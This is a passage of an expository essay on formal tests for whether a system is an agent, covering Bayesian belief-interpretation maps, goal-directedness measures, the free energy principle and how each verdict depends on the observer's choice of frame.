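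The problem with rocks can also arise with people. *PreDCA*, a description of Kosoy's plan for getting an AI to infer and adopt a person's goals, uses the same rarity term to work out which goal someone has. A commenter pointed out that if all sequences of actions were equally probable, the method might assign the person the goal of acting exactly as a copy of their own brain would. This goal takes many bits to describe, but over a long enough life the rarity term would exceed that number. Favouring simple policies is meant to prevent this.

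Kosoy slightly prefers another version, which replaces rarity with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well:

score = K(simplest policy that does at least as well) − K(goal, beliefs)

She could prove more about this version, but no one has yet proved whether the two always agree to within a constant. Here too, an invented goal such as "do exactly what this system does" doesn't raise the score, because it takes about as many bits to describe as the system's policy. The mouse that never misses the cheese, which gets the highest possible MEG, also scores about zero, because its policy, "step toward the cheese", takes no more bits to describe than its goal.

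This version may give low scores to powerful optimisers, the systems we would most like it to recognise. A commenter on the post observed that programs that search explicitly for the best action can be very short. AlphaGo's network seems to have the same problem. A short program that examined every continuation to the end of the game would play Go at least as well, though it would take far too long to choose a move. The simplest equally good policy is therefore short, and the network's millions of learned numbers do not raise its score. Kosoy agreed that the basic measure is only a toy model, and expects a realistic one to count computing time as well as program length.

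## When internal states can be read as beliefs and plans

Kosoy's measure ascribes both a goal and beliefs to a system, based only on its policy. Virgo and colleagues instead start from the system's internal states. They assume that we know which states the system can be in and how its inputs change them, and they ask whether we could consistently interpret those states as beliefs about a hidden world. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as a rational believer's would. Because the assumed knowledge is enough to predict the system without ascribing beliefs to it, they set aside Dennett's question of whether the intentional stance predicts better.

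### Beliefs that obey Bayes' rule

In this approach, a system is a *machine* with a set of states, a set of possible inputs and an update rule. The update rule γ(y′ | y, s) is the probability that the machine moves from state y to state y′ when it receives input s.

To interpret the machine, an observer must also supply a model of the hidden world and an *interpretation map*. The model, φ(s | h), gives the probability of input s if the hidden variable has the value h. The interpretation map, ψ(h | y), assigns a belief to each state by giving the probability that the machine, when in state y, supposedly assigns to h.

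The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input can take the machine from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is the one that Bayes' rule derives from the old belief and the input. When there are finitely many states, inputs and hidden values, the condition is:

if γ(y′ | y, s) > 0, then ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = ψ(s | y) × ψ(h | y′) for every h

Here ψ(s | y) is the probability of the input under the old belief, equal to the sum of ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) over all h. Dividing both sides by ψ(s | y) gives Bayes' rule in its usual form, with ψ(h | y) as the prior and ψ(h | y′) as the posterior. If the hidden variable can change, the model must also include the probability of its next value, and the new belief is about that value.

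The condition doesn't involve the real environment. A machine that we interpret as reasoning about coins will update the same way if we connect it to a rain gauge, and its beliefs will be consistent but false. Virgo and colleagues intended this, since a believer can reason correctly from a mistaken picture of the world.

They also accept a less attractive consequence, which is that the next belief can be anything if the old belief gave the input a probability of zero, because both sides of the equation are then zero. In one of their examples, a machine has three states. Its starting state is interpreted as undecided between "the input is always 1" and "the input is always 2", and the first input moves it to a state interpreted as certainty in one of these hypotheses. If the other input then arrives, the machine can jump to a state at random, and the interpretation still counts as consistent.

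### Two counters

Suppose a machine receives the results of coin tosses and stores two numbers, i for heads and j for tails, both starting at 1. We can interpret it as estimating the coin's bias h, the probability of heads. The interpretation map assigns to each state a belief whose density is proportional to

h^(i − 1) × (1 − h)^(j − 1)

At the start the density is flat, so every bias is equally credible. After three heads the machine is in state (4, 1), and the density is 4h³. If the next flip is also heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by h, the probability of heads, and divides it by 4/5, the average probability of heads under the old belief. This gives 5h⁴, which is the belief that the map assigns to the new state, (5, 1). The same calculation works for every state, so the interpretation is consistent.

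A simpler machine stores only the difference d between the numbers of heads and tails. We can interpret it as weighing two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or with probability 0.3. If it starts undecided, the odds in favour of 0.7 are

0.7^d / 0.3^d = (7/3)^d

Each heads multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each tails divides them by 7/3, as Bayes' rule requires. At d = 3 the odds are about 12.7 to 1.

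| Tosses | Two counts: probability that the next toss is heads | Difference d | Odds for 0.7 against 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, no tails | 0.80 | 3 | 12.7 to 1 |
| 103 heads, 100 tails | 0.51 | 3 | 12.7 to 1 |
| 10 heads, 10 tails | 0.50 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

The first two records leave the second machine in the same state. Interpreting it as estimating the bias the way the first machine does would require that state to stand for two different beliefs, which the condition rules out.

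But it doesn't reduce the interpretations to one. Virgo and colleagues used biases of 0.75 and 0.25 for the second machine, which makes the odds 27 to 1 at d = 3. Biases of 0.6 and 0.4 are equally consistent and give about 3.4 to 1. Any of these interpretations can also be applied to the first machine, because its two counts determine their difference. After three heads, we can say that it expects heads next with probability 0.80, or 0.67 if we interpret it as choosing between biases of 0.7 and 0.3. Examining the machine can't settle which interpretation is right, although Virgo and colleagues leave open that its history might, for example if a designer had one interpretation in mind.

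### One missed toss in a million

The condition depends only on whether γ(y′ | y, s) is greater than zero, meaning whether the transition is possible. A transition that happens once in a million times therefore imposes the same requirement as one that always happens.

Suppose the difference counter misses one toss in a million. If it is at 3 and the coin lands heads, it will almost certainly move to 4, but it could stay at 3. Since the same belief and input can lead to either state, both states must represent the same posterior. They cannot do so if 3 stands for odds of 12.7 to 1 and 4 for odds of 29.6 to 1. The same argument applies to every pair of neighbouring states, so any consistent interpretation that never rules out heads must assign the same belief to every state.

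Virgo and colleagues prove more generally that if every input could take a finite machine from any state to any other, all its states must represent the same belief. Whatever the machine's current belief, it must give some input a probability above zero. If that input arrives, any state could come next, so every state must represent the belief updated on that input. Under this interpretation, the machine never learns anything. Every machine has a trivial interpretation like this.

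This makes the test very fragile. A counter with a one-in-a-million fault fails, though nobody would say that the fault stops it from keeping track of a coin. A counter that stops at 10 also fails, because one more heads should raise the odds but leaves the count unchanged. The obvious remedy is to accept beliefs that change approximately as they should. Virgo and colleagues expect that a similar condition exists for approximate reasoning but don't supply one, and Biehl and Virgo also consider only exact updating when they add goals.

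### Adding goals and actions

A machine that only updates beliefs is a reasoner and not yet an agent. Biehl and Virgo therefore consider machines whose states also determine an output, and interpret each machine as solving a partially observable Markov decision process. The observer now supplies hidden states, a model of how actions change them and a reward function. An interpretation must meet two conditions:

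1. The beliefs about the hidden states change by Bayes' rule, allowing for the effects of the machine's own actions.
2. In every state, the machine's output is the optimal action for the belief assigned to that state.

The worked example comes from a decision problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The world is in one of two hidden conditions, 1 or 2. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which we interpret as the probability it assigns to condition 1. It takes action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

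Suppose m is 0.5, so the machine takes action 2. According to the model, the world will then be in condition 1 with probability 0.45. The machine now receives input 2, which has a probability of 0.1 in condition 1 and 0.6 in condition 2. The new belief should be

0.45 × 0.1 / (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.6) = 0.12

and this is the number that the machine's update rule produces. If input 2 arrives again, m falls to about 0.105 and the machine switches to action 1.

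The second requirement is hard to meet because an optimal action has to account for costs beyond the next step. Action 1 costs 4 in condition 1 and −4 in condition 2, while action 2 costs 0 and −3. (Biehl and Virgo list these numbers as rewards, but the machine's choices are optimal only if they are costs.) At m = 0.12, action 1 has the lower expected cost on the next step, −3.04 against −2.64, but the machine correctly chooses action 2 because of later costs. A machine that updated its beliefs perfectly but considered only the next step would switch actions at m = 0.2 and fail the requirement.

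The machine never observes the rewards or costs, and neither they nor the hidden states have to exist outside the interpretation. The actions can also be imaginary. Biehl and Virgo point out that a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences the hidden world.

### A goal for every behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) return to outward behaviour and ask which goals and beliefs we may attribute to a system if we know how it would respond to every sequence of inputs. They represent a goal and a set of beliefs together as an imagined environment that sometimes produces a success signal. The system can't see this signal, and its supposed aim is to make it occur at least once. An attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would have a higher chance of success in that environment.

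Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because we can imagine an environment in which success never happens and all behaviour is equally good. The definition of Jørgensen and colleagues has the same loophole, since a constant utility function makes a rock count as an agent.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves that requiring the goal to make the system's behaviour the only optimal one excludes only randomness. For any deterministic system, we can describe an environment that sends random inputs and produces success with probability 3/4 at every step, as long as the behaviour so far matches the system's own. After any deviation, success becomes impossible. The system's actual behaviour eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other behaviour does worse because it might deviate before the first success.

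A goal can uniquely specify a system's behaviour if and only if the system is deterministic. A system that chooses at random can't be uniquely optimal, because its chance of success is an average over the behaviours it mixes, and at least one of these must do at least as well as the average. McGregor and colleagues call this, in a sense, a "no-go theorem" for the hope that agents behave in some special way that observers could test for. They mention Orseau and colleagues' test as one that has to overcome this problem. That test partly addresses it by comparing how well different hypotheses predict behaviour, and it can give elaborate goals a low prior. McGregor and colleagues' framework has no such ranking, and they admit that it lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others.

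The other main result is about how the attributed beliefs change. Suppose you need to get a message to a friend and have left her a note, which she finds with probability 0.9. If she finds it, she goes to her office, and otherwise she stays at home. You have time for one phone call. She is probably at the office, but it is better to ring her home, because if she is at the office she already has the message. Ringing home raises her chance of getting it from 0.9 to 1.

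An observer who assumes that you are acting optimally can therefore attribute to you the belief that she is at home. In general, a system that is optimal for some imagined environment stays optimal as events unfold, provided that the observer updates the attributed beliefs on the system's inputs and actions and also on the assumption that success has not yet occurred. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating *value-laden filtering*. The observer can instead describe the goal so that success happens at most once, and then ordinary updating works. The phone call is also compatible with this second description, in which you believe she is probably at the office but see no value in telling her twice.

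Value-laden filtering can fail for systems with limited memory. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* adapts a well-known puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether they have already passed any exits. For a driver without memory, the only optimal policy is to turn off with probability 1/2 at every exit, which succeeds one time in four. After passing the first exit, a driver whose beliefs updated properly would be certain to take the next one, but this driver still turns off with probability 1/2.

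### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers of computation have faced a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object goes through the steps of every simple program. A rock's microscopic state never exactly repeats, so we can label its state at the first moment "step 1", its state at the next moment "step 2", and so on. John Searle claimed that a wall, under a suitable description, is running the word processor WordStar. David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a system runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right steps with a different input or starting state. Labeling the states that actually occurred does not show that the system meets this condition.

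The consistency condition includes a requirement of this kind, because it covers every possible transition, not just those that occur. Suppose we toss a coin beside a rock and label the rock's successive states with the values of the difference counter. The labels fit this series of tosses, but the rock would have reached the same next state if the coin had landed the other way. We would therefore have to label that state with both the posterior for heads and the posterior for tails, which can be equal only if the coin carries no information about the hidden variable. So we can't interpret the rock as learning about the coin.

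Putnam's argument still works when the system doesn't need to learn anything. Suppose the hidden variable is the current step of a program that takes no input. We can interpret the rock's first state as certainty that the program is at step 1, its second state as certainty that it is at step 2, and so on. This interpretation is consistent if the rock changes deterministically. The rock then counts as having accurate beliefs about an imaginary program, which is perhaps no more satisfactory than saying that it runs the program.

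Requiring a machine to respond to inputs doesn't remove the difficulty either. For any deterministic machine, we can invent a hidden world that is an exact copy of the machine and receives the same inputs. We can then interpret each state of the machine as certainty that the copy is in the same state, and this belief always updates correctly. We can also invent a reward for whatever action the machine takes in each state, so every deterministic machine solves a decision problem in Biehl and Virgo's sense. Even the counter that stops at 10, which could not be interpreted as having beliefs about coins, can be interpreted as having correct beliefs about another counter that stops at 10.

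Requiring consistency rules out particular interpretations, which is sometimes very informative, but the existence of a consistent interpretation is almost no evidence that a deterministic system is an agent. To decide whether it is one, an observer has to restrict the hidden worlds and goals, either by preferring simple ones or by requiring the beliefs to be about the system's real surroundings.

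### Beliefs about the actual surroundings

Regulators, systems that keep something within acceptable limits, are a natural place to look for such beliefs. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. Researchers in artificial life have since built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reconcile the 1970 claim with these systems by changing what counts as having a model.

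The theorem applies to a machine, its environment and a set of acceptable combinations of their states, chosen by the observer. The machine is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a set that the machine and environment never leave once they are in it. By the theorem, an observer can then interpret the machine as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs cover which states of the environment are possible, but not how probable each one is.

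A clock can switch a shutter every twelve hours to keep it open by day and closed by night. If the shutter starts in the correct state, it is open only by day and closed only by night, so we can interpret its open state as the belief that it is day. The rock in the pipe also counts as a good regulator, as long as the pipe never widens, and its single state stands for the unchanging belief that the pipe is the rock's size. Virgo and colleagues allow for trivial models like this one, which is how they account for successful systems that seem to have no model.

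A related result in engineering, the internal model principle, is that certain controllers must contain a model of whatever disturbs the thing they control. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that any controller with an internal model in this sense also has a consistent interpretation in terms of beliefs about what is possible. But like the shutter's beliefs, these keep up with the hidden world because they change on the same schedule, and observations do not affect them.

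### The free energy principle

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the 2000s, ties beliefs much more closely to the surroundings. According to the principle, if a system stays distinct from its environment over time, its internal states encode beliefs about what is outside, and these states change as if to make the beliefs more accurate. Free energy supposedly falls as they change. For a given observation, it is lowest when the encoded belief equals the exact Bayesian posterior.

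Virgo and colleagues reconstruct how the principle assigns beliefs. It divides all variables into internal states, external states, and the sensory and active states between them, which form a boundary called a *Markov blanket*. It assumes that the system has settled into a stable long-run distribution, and that once the sensory and active states are known, the external states give no further information about the internal ones. For each sensory state, we then pair the average internal state with the average external state.

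Suppose that when half of a cell's receptors are occupied, the sugar concentration outside averages 20 units and the level of some protein inside averages 5. A protein level of 5 then encodes a bell-shaped belief centred on a concentration of 20. The pairing works only if different sensory states go with different average protein levels.

This recipe yields one belief for each internal state, whereas the consistency approach allows many. But the model behind the beliefs comes from the actual environment and so, as Biehl and Virgo point out, cannot differ from it. The cell can misjudge the sugar on a particular occasion but can't have a mistaken general picture of its world. The recipe also ascribes beliefs very widely. The temperature at the centre of a stone varies with the temperature at its surface, which varies with the air temperature, so the centre may well encode a belief about the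 weather. McGregor and colleagues note that proponents of the principle have ascribed mental states to non-living systems since its earliest papers.

Critics have mostly attacked the mathematics. Martin Biehl, who also works on interpretation maps, published a critique with Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai in 2021. They gave counterexamples to a central step in the original argument and showed that different papers had defined the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied by discussing which influences between the variables the argument allows and how exact and approximate inference differ.

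Miguel Aguilera and colleagues then examined some of the simplest systems to which the principle could apply, linear ones with random noise and weak connections. They found that its requirements held only within a narrow range of parameters that excluded the asymmetry between sensing and acting typical of living things. They also objected that the argument confuses the change in a system's average state with the average of its changes.

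The principle's defenders have revised it in response to some of these problems, but the revisions don't always make the beliefs easier to interpret. A 2021 version by Da Costa, Friston and colleagues drops the assumption that external states act on internal ones only through the senses, and assumes only the statistical independence that defines the blanket. Virgo and colleagues observe that external states may then influence internal states directly, which makes it harder to treat the sensory states as a machine's inputs. In a comment on Aguilera's critique, Parr allowed the system's model to differ from its actual environment, as the consistency approach already did.

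Virgo and colleagues don't know whether the beliefs assigned by the principle satisfy a consistency condition of their own, but they presume that any such condition would describe approximate inference. They also suggest taking a useful idea from the principle, which is to prefer, among consistent interpretations, the one whose model is closest to the real environment. If the difference counter is connected to a coin whose bias is either 0.7 or 0.3, this preference would give us a reason to interpret the counter's state as a belief about those two biases rather than about 0.75 and 0.25.

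## How the verdict depends on the observer's choices

Preferring interpretations that match a system's real surroundings is a choice, and every test requires choices of this kind. The observer has to pick prior probabilities, a list of possible goals, a boundary around the system and the variables that describe it. Changing any of these can change the verdict even when the system's behaviour stays the same.

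### Priors

When Orseau and colleagues' formulas compared four goals with devices that could respond with any mixture of the four moves, the system that moved right ten times in a row had a 0.87 probability of being an agent. That probability falls if the observer instead considers only four devices, each of which always makes one particular move apart from occasional errors, which work as they do for agents. "Always moves right" and "wants the goal on the right" then each give the record a likelihood of 1/11, and each has a prior of 1/4 within its family, so both mixtures come to about 0.0227. The posterior probability of an agent is 0.5, and it will stay there however many more times the system moves right.

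Other changes to the priors matter less in the long run. If the observer keeps the original devices but considers a hundred goals, only one of which lies to the right, the posterior is 0.21 after ten moves and 0.95 after a hundred.

The ideal version of the test seems to avoid such choices by including every rule that a computer program can express. A program of ℓ bits gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. But some of these programs plan. One might consist of an interpreter that works out the best action for any goal, followed by a description of one particular goal. This program behaves exactly like an agent, yet it counts as a device because it is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. If the interpreter takes c bits, describing an agent as a device costs at most c bits more than describing its goal, so

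M_device ≥ 2^−c × M_agent

The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed 2^c to 1. With a ten-bit interpreter, the limit would be about 1,000 to 1, even for a system that had won a million games of Go. The limit depends on the programming language, which the observer chooses. If the language had planning built in as a single instruction, c would be close to zero and the posterior probability of an agent could barely rise above one half.

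Orseau and colleagues suggest that a *speed prior*, which also penalises programs for taking a long time to run, would greatly weaken this limit. A device that contains a planner has to search for the best move at every step, and in Go this would take so long that the device would have negligible weight. The agent side avoids this penalty because its weight depends only on the length of its goal. If every device can also be represented as an agent, everything may now look like an agent. The researchers suggest a possible correction, which is to give a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. For a goal of 20 bits, that lowers the weight by a factor of about a million. They offer no argument for a correction of exactly this size, so borderline verdicts would depend on an arbitrary choice.

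### Goals and mistakes

The observer also has to decide which goals to consider and how badly a system may pursue them and still count as an agent. Behaviour alone can't settle this, because a reward function of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed in work that Abel and colleagues cite. A rock could count as an agent for the same reason. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, like the choice of units for rewards, and some disappears if the observer can watch the system act in enough different environments.

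Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that remains even then, because the system may be irrational. They split a policy into a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the actor's biases. If a mouse always steps toward the cheese, each of these pairs predicts its steps perfectly:

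| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Picks the best action | Cheese is good |
| Picks the worst action | Cheese is bad |
| Steps toward the cheese whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for a step toward the cheese, 0 for any other |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest pair, meaning the one with the shortest program, doesn't work in any reasonable programming language. Every pair is a way of computing the policy, so the shortest program for the policy can't be much longer than the shortest pair. The pair with zero rewards and the pair that rewards the steps themselves add almost nothing to the policy's program, so they are about as short as a pair can be. Reversing a pair also adds little length, since turning "picks the best, likes cheese" into "picks the worst, dislikes cheese" takes only two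 minus signs.

They also argue that the pair most people would find sensible is considerably longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of these people would have to classify the effect as a bias and state its size, which seems larger for chocolate than for wine.

This part of the argument is less convincing. If the behaviour really does come from goals and biases, a complicated pair could still be the shortest way to generate it. The argument may also prove too much. We could split physics into laws and starting conditions in equally silly ways, such as an empty universe with a law that lists everything that will happen, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. But even if the sensible pair were the shortest, its reversed version would be only a few bits longer.

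Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions can't be learned from observation. People often agree about one another's goals, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

Tests of agency also need such assumptions. Orseau and colleagues allow only planners that pick a best action except when they make random errors. If they allowed every planner, the agent family would include one that steps toward the cheese whatever the rewards are. That planner behaves just like a device, so the two families would no longer be distinct. MEG does allow reversed planners, so it can't distinguish a mouse that loves cheese from one that hates it and always chooses badly. This is tolerable in a measure of whether a system has a goal, but it would be a serious flaw in a method for finding out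 what somebody wants.

### Where the system ends

Programs that learn to play video games often shrink each image of the screen before a neural network processes it. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) points out that we can treat the shrinking as part of the learner or as part of its environment. The program runs the same either way, but some of the quantities that describe it change.

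In Jiang's simplest example, a learner faces two situations equally often and has only one action, which pays 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learner can't tell the situations apart and always predicts 0.5. If we treat this limitation as part of the learner, there are two situations and its prediction is wrong in both. If we treat it as part of the environment, there is one situation with a random payout that averages 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right. The best possible policy can also depend on where we draw the boundary between learner and environment. The average reward of a fixed policy does not, because we can measure it by running the policy and averaging the results, without deciding where that boundary lies.

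MEG scores also depend on where the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment. A short-sighted mouse, for example, sees the cheese on the correct side four times in five and always steps toward the side where it sees the cheese. If the eyes count as part of the mouse, its input is the cheese's real position, so it steps toward the cheese with probability 0.8 and scores 0.19 nats. If the eyes count as part of the environment, its input is the image. Always stepping toward the image is the best it can do, so it scores the maximum of 0.69 nats. The mouse eats equally often either way. Both scores are correct, because the first is for the eyes and brain together and the second is for the brain alone.

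### Leaving a variable out

The causal test depends on which variables the model includes, in addition to which of them count as mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint affects the finished thermometer, which affects whether its readings are correct. Leaving out one of these variables changes the labels that the algorithms give to the others:

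| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| No blueprint | Not included | Decision | Utility |
| No correctness | Decision | Utility | Not included |

If people switched to a different temperature scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint. In a model without the blueprint, the designer's response can appear only in the rule for the thermometer, so the thermometer seems to be what adapts. In general, omitting a decision from a model turns the variables that the decision directly affects into decisions, and omitting a utility turns the utility's direct causes into utilities.

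Kenton and colleagues consider all these labels reasonable in context, because someone did decide to produce that kind of thermometer. The label "decision" would mislead only a person who expected the finished thermometer to adapt to a new scale by itself. Kenton and colleagues also advise that it should be clear how to measure and set each variable, that its possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and that no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. This advice rules out some bad models, but all three versions of the thermometer example seem to follow it.

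### Two agents or one

*Coarse-graining*, which means describing a system with fewer or broader variables so that fine distinctions disappear, can change how many agents the causal test finds. An actor-critic program, a common design for learning by trial and error, has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward for each. Kenton and colleagues set the actor's utility to the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility to −(reward − prediction)², which is highest when the prediction is accurate.

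Suppose the actor goes left because the critic predicts 0.7 for going left and 0.3 for going right. The experimenter then changes the environment so that going right gives more reward. As long as the experimenter holds the critic's policy fixed, the actor keeps going left, because its utility is the critic's prediction, not the reward. Once the critic can adapt, its predictions change and the actor switches. If the model has separate variables for all of this, the algorithms find two agents with different utilities. If it contains only the action, the resulting state and the reward, they find a single agent that acts to get reward.

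Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as accurate. They reject another, in which the critic is the only agent, because it would lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the program isn't trying to influence its environment or its reward.

The MEG score depends on how finely the observer records actions. Consider a mouse with four possible moves, only one of which leads to cheese. It makes that move half the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. If an observer records only whether the mouse moved toward the cheese, its behavior matches a random choice between two options, so it scores zero. An observer who records all four directions expects a random mouse to find the cheese a quarter of the time, and gives this one a score of 0.14 nats.

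The choice of outcomes can matter even more. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if the choice of goals is wide enough, because one possible goal is to do exactly what the system does. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces would not be very informative. They propose scoring goals about other variables, such as the states of the environment, and mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative.

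Leaving out the actions isn't always enough. On the icy floor, the mouse that steps right whatever happens still gets the maximum of 0.69 for being on the right-hand square, since stepping right is the best way to get there. A score may also be misleadingly low if the system pursues something that the observer didn't think to measure.

### The four parts of a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that this dependence on choices is unavoidable, and call a complete set of such choices a *frame*. Under their definition, taken largely from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that whether a system has each of these properties depends on a choice.

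To show how the boundary can vary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick in someone's hand, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. A bird is the source of its own flapping, while a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. In a causal model, though, what counts as the source depends on the variables, as it did for the thermometer.

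An observer who attributes goals to a system needs a principle for dismissing silly ones, since a rock's behaviour is consistent with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To judge whether a system is adaptive, the observer must decide which changes count. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself does.

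Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work. They make a good case that nobody can reach a verdict without choosing a frame, but this doesn't mean that every verdict changes with the frame. An agent must have all four properties, so a system that adapts in no frame worth using is not an agent in any of them.

Abel and colleagues also call the observer's choices arbitrary, which is a much stronger claim than saying that agency is relative to them. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, but once we have chosen a frame, a train's speed is not up to us, and a formula converts it to any other frame. Abel and colleagues offer no formula for converting a verdict about agency from one set of choices to another.

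### Relative but not arbitrary

Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" helps explain how a description can depend on an observer's choice and still be objectively good or bad. He considered pictures of black and white bars with varying amounts of random noise. On his account, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every dot. If noise has flipped one in ten dots in a picture of 900, we can describe the bars briefly and specify the flipped dots with about 420 more bits, instead of using 900 bits to list every dot. If noise has flipped half the dots, describing the bars saves no bits for any observer.

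Two people can describe the same picture differently, one using a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a more intricate pattern with fewer. Dennett thought that both could be right, and that each person's purposes would determine which description suited them.

The two accurate graphs of the actor-critic program are alternatives of this kind. The graph with one agent is enough to predict what the program will learn to do if the rewards change. Someone who plans to replace the critic needs the graph with two agents, which implies that the actor will follow the new critic's predictions. The graph in which only the critic is an agent is wrong whatever the purpose, because it misidentifies what the program is trying to influence.

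Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power, though they leave comparing this principle with others to future research. The principle needs at least one restriction, because an observer can make prediction easy by choosing trivial variables. For example, if the only variable is whether the rock is still a rock, the predictions will be perfect. We therefore have to decide what we want to predict before we compare frames. That decision reflects our interests, but once we have made it, which frame predicts best is a question of fact.

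Some researchers would prefer agency not to depend on an observer. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The paper instead sorts systems by how they process information. Some only react, some have a memory but follow a fixed rule, and some change their rule as a result of their own activity. Only systems of the third kind can be agents.

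This proposal also needs a frame. A neural network that is learning changes its rule if we count its connection strengths as part of the rule, but follows one fixed rule for using and updating them if we count them as part of its memory. The distinction is hard to apply consistently even in the paper's own examples. It lists on/off thermostats among the systems that merely react and "bang-bang" thermostats among those with a memory, although bang-bang control is the engineering term for switching something fully on or off.

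López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object to letting observers supply the goals. A flame and a hurricane can be as stable as a cell, so if an observer only has to identify a state that the system seems to prefer, all three qualify. They want the standards of success to come from the system's own work of keeping itself in existence. A cell has to keep rebuilding its membrane, so damage to the membrane is bad for the cell whatever anyone else thinks. This is a principled way to choose goals, but it counts against a chess program, whose goal came from its programmers. It also leaves the observer with other choices, since López-Díaz and Gershenson acknowledge that the causal role of a biological structure can change with the scale and with the phenomenon one wants to explain.

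*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agency relative to choices the observer must make, including what lies outside the system, which features count as objects and how far ahead to look. The paper denies that this makes agency an arbitrary effect of the observer, and it compares systems only under the same choices.

That makes comparisons fair, but the results can still depend on which choices the systems share. When the observer records all four directions, the mouse that finds the cheese half the time scores 0.14, and a mouse that picks among its four moves at random scores zero. When the observer records only whether each mouse moved toward the cheese, the first scores zero and the random mouse scores 0.13, because it moves toward the cheese only a quarter of the time and so seems to be avoiding it. Here we have good reason to prefer the finer description, since the four directions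 are the moves the mice can actually make.

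## Whether the verdicts come in degrees

Even after an observer has chosen a frame, a number such as 0.14 or 0.87 could still measure how confident the observer is that the system has a goal, how strongly the system pursues that goal, or how many different situations the system can handle.

An observer's confidence that a system has a goal, how reliably the system pursues it, and the range of situations the system copes with can vary separately. Suppose an observer watches one mouse for 1,000 trials, and it steps toward the cheese 60% of the time. A second mouse never misses, but the observer sees only three of its trials. A model that gives the first mouse a goal and the right error rate predicts each step better than coin-flipping by an average of only 0.02 nats, but over 1,000 trials this adds up to odds of more than 500 million to one. The advantage for the second mouse is 0.69 nats per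 step, which gives odds of 8 to 1 after three trials. The observer is therefore far more confident that the first mouse has a goal, even though it pursues the cheese less reliably. If the first mouse also changes its step when the ice changes, and the second doesn't, the first copes with more situations too.

### Confidence grows while the system stays the same

A posterior probability expresses confidence. Suppose the agent description predicts a system's steps better than the device description by 0.05 nats per step on average, and the two start out equally probable. After n steps,

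P(agent | record) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.05n))

The posterior is 0.73 after 20 steps, 0.95 after 60 and 0.99995 after 200, though the system is the same throughout. Statisticians call this tendency *model selection consistency*. *Computing Bayes factors for evidence-accumulation models using Warp-III bridge sampling* explains that the evidence should pick out the correct model once there are enough observations. A posterior of 0.5 usually means that the record is too short or that the two descriptions make nearly the same predictions, so it doesn't show that the system is half an agent.

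A better candidate for a degree is the gain per step:

gain per step = (log M_agent − log M_device) / number of steps

*Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* points out that a ratio of likelihoods compares the prediction errors that two models accumulate one step at a time, so it makes sense to divide by the number of steps. In the example, the gain per step stays at 0.05 however long the observer watches. In the maze of Orseau and colleagues, the agent description gains 0.17 nats per step on the roundabout route to the blue balloon. On the random path, the device description gains only 0.025 nats per step, a more sensible summary than its posterior of 0.92.

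The gain is also meaningful when both descriptions are wrong, as they usually are. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* shows that, for two models fixed in advance, the gain per observation converges to the difference between their distances from the truth. Here, that difference is how much closer the description with a goal comes to the system's actual behavior than the one without.

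### Limits of the gain per step

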